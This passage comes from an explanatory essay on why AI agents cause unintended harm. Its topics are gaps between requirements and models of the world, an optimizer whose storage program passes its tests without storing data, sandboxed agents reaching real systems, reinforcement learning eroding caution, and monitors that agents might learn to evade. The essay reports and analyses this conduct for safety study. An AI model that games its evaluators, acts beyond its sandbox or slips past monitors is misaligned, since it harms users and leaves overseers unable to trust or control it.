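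Liu and colleagues recommend borrowing remedies from robotics, including domain randomization, which here means training with random typos, confusing tools and failed connections. Their paper is mainly a research agenda and doesn't test whether this training makes agents safer. The reward gap it describes concerns speed and expense. Designers who add penalties for delay and expense still have to decide what other losses users would object to.

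### Omissions that an agent can find

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give a more pessimistic account, based on agents that write software. An agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

Here P is the program, R the written requirements and M a model of the conditions in which the program will run. The evaluator E can be a set of tests or a mathematical proof. The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and what people actually want, and the *model gap* is the difference between M and the real world. In the warehouse example, the missing penalty for blocking the fire exit is a requirement gap, and the oil missing from M is a model gap.

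The main example is a program that stores values and returns them on request. An automated optimizer made it six times faster, and the new version passed every test, but it no longer stored any values. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could regenerate them when asked. Nobody had written down that a storage program must store what users give it, and the test data didn't resemble real data.

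Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody can certify that either gap is closed. They cite McCarthy's qualification problem and add that people often discover what they want only by seeing a program do something else. A proof based on a description of the world also cannot show that the description leaves out nothing important. They allow exceptions for bounded problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so engineers can check that it adds every pair correctly, but that check doesn't show whether the circuit will overheat.

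All this applies equally to human programmers. The added concern with AI agents is that they search much faster, which makes the gaps more dangerous. Suppose one in 10,000 versions of a program exploits an omission and scores higher than any version that doesn't. A person who tries 20 versions has a 0.2% chance of producing such a program, while an agent that tries 30,000 has a 95% chance. An evaluator that keeps the highest score will then select it. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit simulator errors in the same way.

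Adding automated reviewers may not help, because reviewers that work from the same requirements and the same description of the world can all miss the same omission. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want people to judge how programs behave in use and to revise the requirements, the model or the evaluator after each failure. They also recommend releasing programs in stages and limiting what each one can access.

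Krentsel and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the framework, so the cases show that agents do find omissions, but not how often. One case is an audit of a well-known programming benchmark, in which 7.8% of the solutions the benchmark had accepted as correct failed the original developers' tests. Krentsel and colleagues classify this as false acceptance without established exploitation. A weak evaluator lets through bad work even when nobody has optimized against it. The deleted home folders are another case of harm without exploitation.

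Detected misbehaviour does not always increase as agents become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. But *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's next model by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Better training or safeguards can evidently outweigh the effect of greater capability, at least on the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors can detect. A monitor with the same omissions as the training environment would miss behaviour that exploits them.

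### Sandboxes with a connection to the world

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had affected real organizations from environments meant to be isolated. OpenAI traced its case to a research model it had been training by reinforcement learning. Krentsel and colleagues, citing Anthropic's disclosure, report that Anthropic found three such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed.

These environments left out their own connection to the outside world. A designer who believes that a sandbox is sealed has no reason to penalize effects outside it. If that belief is wrong, the agent can cause real harm outside the sandbox, and no penalty discourages any of it.

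Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than an AI model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the agent. On this view, the fault lay in the isolation, which engineers can fix without changing the model. Krentsel and colleagues agree that better isolation would have contained the incidents, but they also hold the models partly responsible, because Anthropic's models continued to treat real systems as part of the exercise despite evidence that they were real.

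The two explanations are compatible and call for different remedies. OpenAI plans to use both kinds, by strengthening security for its research systems and changing how it trains and audits its models. It had paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

### Dangers the model has read about

Before any reinforcement learning, language models go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. This gives them an advantage over the warehouse robot, which may not know that people mind scratches on a wall. The text includes many complaints about such scratches, along with fire regulations, accident reports and accounts from people who regret deleting the wrong folder. A language model may therefore recognize a hazard that the penalties don't cover. If it did so reliably, designers wouldn't need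 a complete list of hazards to penalize.

Krentsel and colleagues accept that agents have such broad knowledge, but argue that nobody can count on them to apply it when the requirements don't state it. The optimizer produced a storage program that didn't store data, although any competent engineer knows that it must, and a language model that can explain what such a program is for presumably has that knowledge too.

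Reinforcement learning could weaken the link between knowing about a danger and avoiding it. Suppose an agent stops to ask, "Is it all right to delete these?" In training, the question takes time, and a grader that only runs tests gives no reward for it. Runs without the question score slightly higher, so training favours them. The agent can still explain why deleting files is risky, but it becomes less likely to act on that knowledge. Caution is more likely to survive training where it doesn't lower the agent's score or where it is rewarded.

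The case of the three virtual machines fits this account. GPT-5.6 Sol stated afterwards that unsaved work might be gone, so it had the relevant knowledge, but it hadn't checked before acting. OpenAI suspects that such behaviour comes partly from the model's greater persistence, and finds it more pronounced when the instructions emphasize persistence. This supports the account only indirectly, since OpenAI didn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

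Some evidence is more hopeful. Even the lowest score thezvi lists, for a model that preceded GPT-5.2-Codex, is 66%, so that model avoided destructive actions in about two-thirds of a test designed to provoke them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to cause data loss, take excessive access or carry out unauthorized transactions in realistic workplace tests. These harms are varied enough that separate penalties for each seem unlikely to explain the improvement. But all these models had safety training as well as pretraining, and the comparisons don't separate the effects of the two.

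High scores on named hazards are less informative, because models were already known to be able to learn a list. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 in tests of whether it asks for confirmation appropriately around financial transactions, and 0.99 for high-stakes messages, but OpenAI trains its models to follow an explicit policy on such actions.

A model's knowledge of danger can also be useful for monitoring another model. OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, and it assigns the second-highest severity level to misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and would strongly object to. That definition doesn't mention files, virtual machines or any other particular hazard. It comes closer to covering a blocked fire exit than a penalty on irreversible changes does, because the harm doesn't have to be permanent.

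Designers could use the same judgement as a penalty in training, but the agent might then learn to do things the monitor misses, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker. The monitor also depends on what the record contains. If nothing in the session shows that a folder held the only copy of the delivery records, the monitoring model has no more evidence than the agent that deleting it is harmful.
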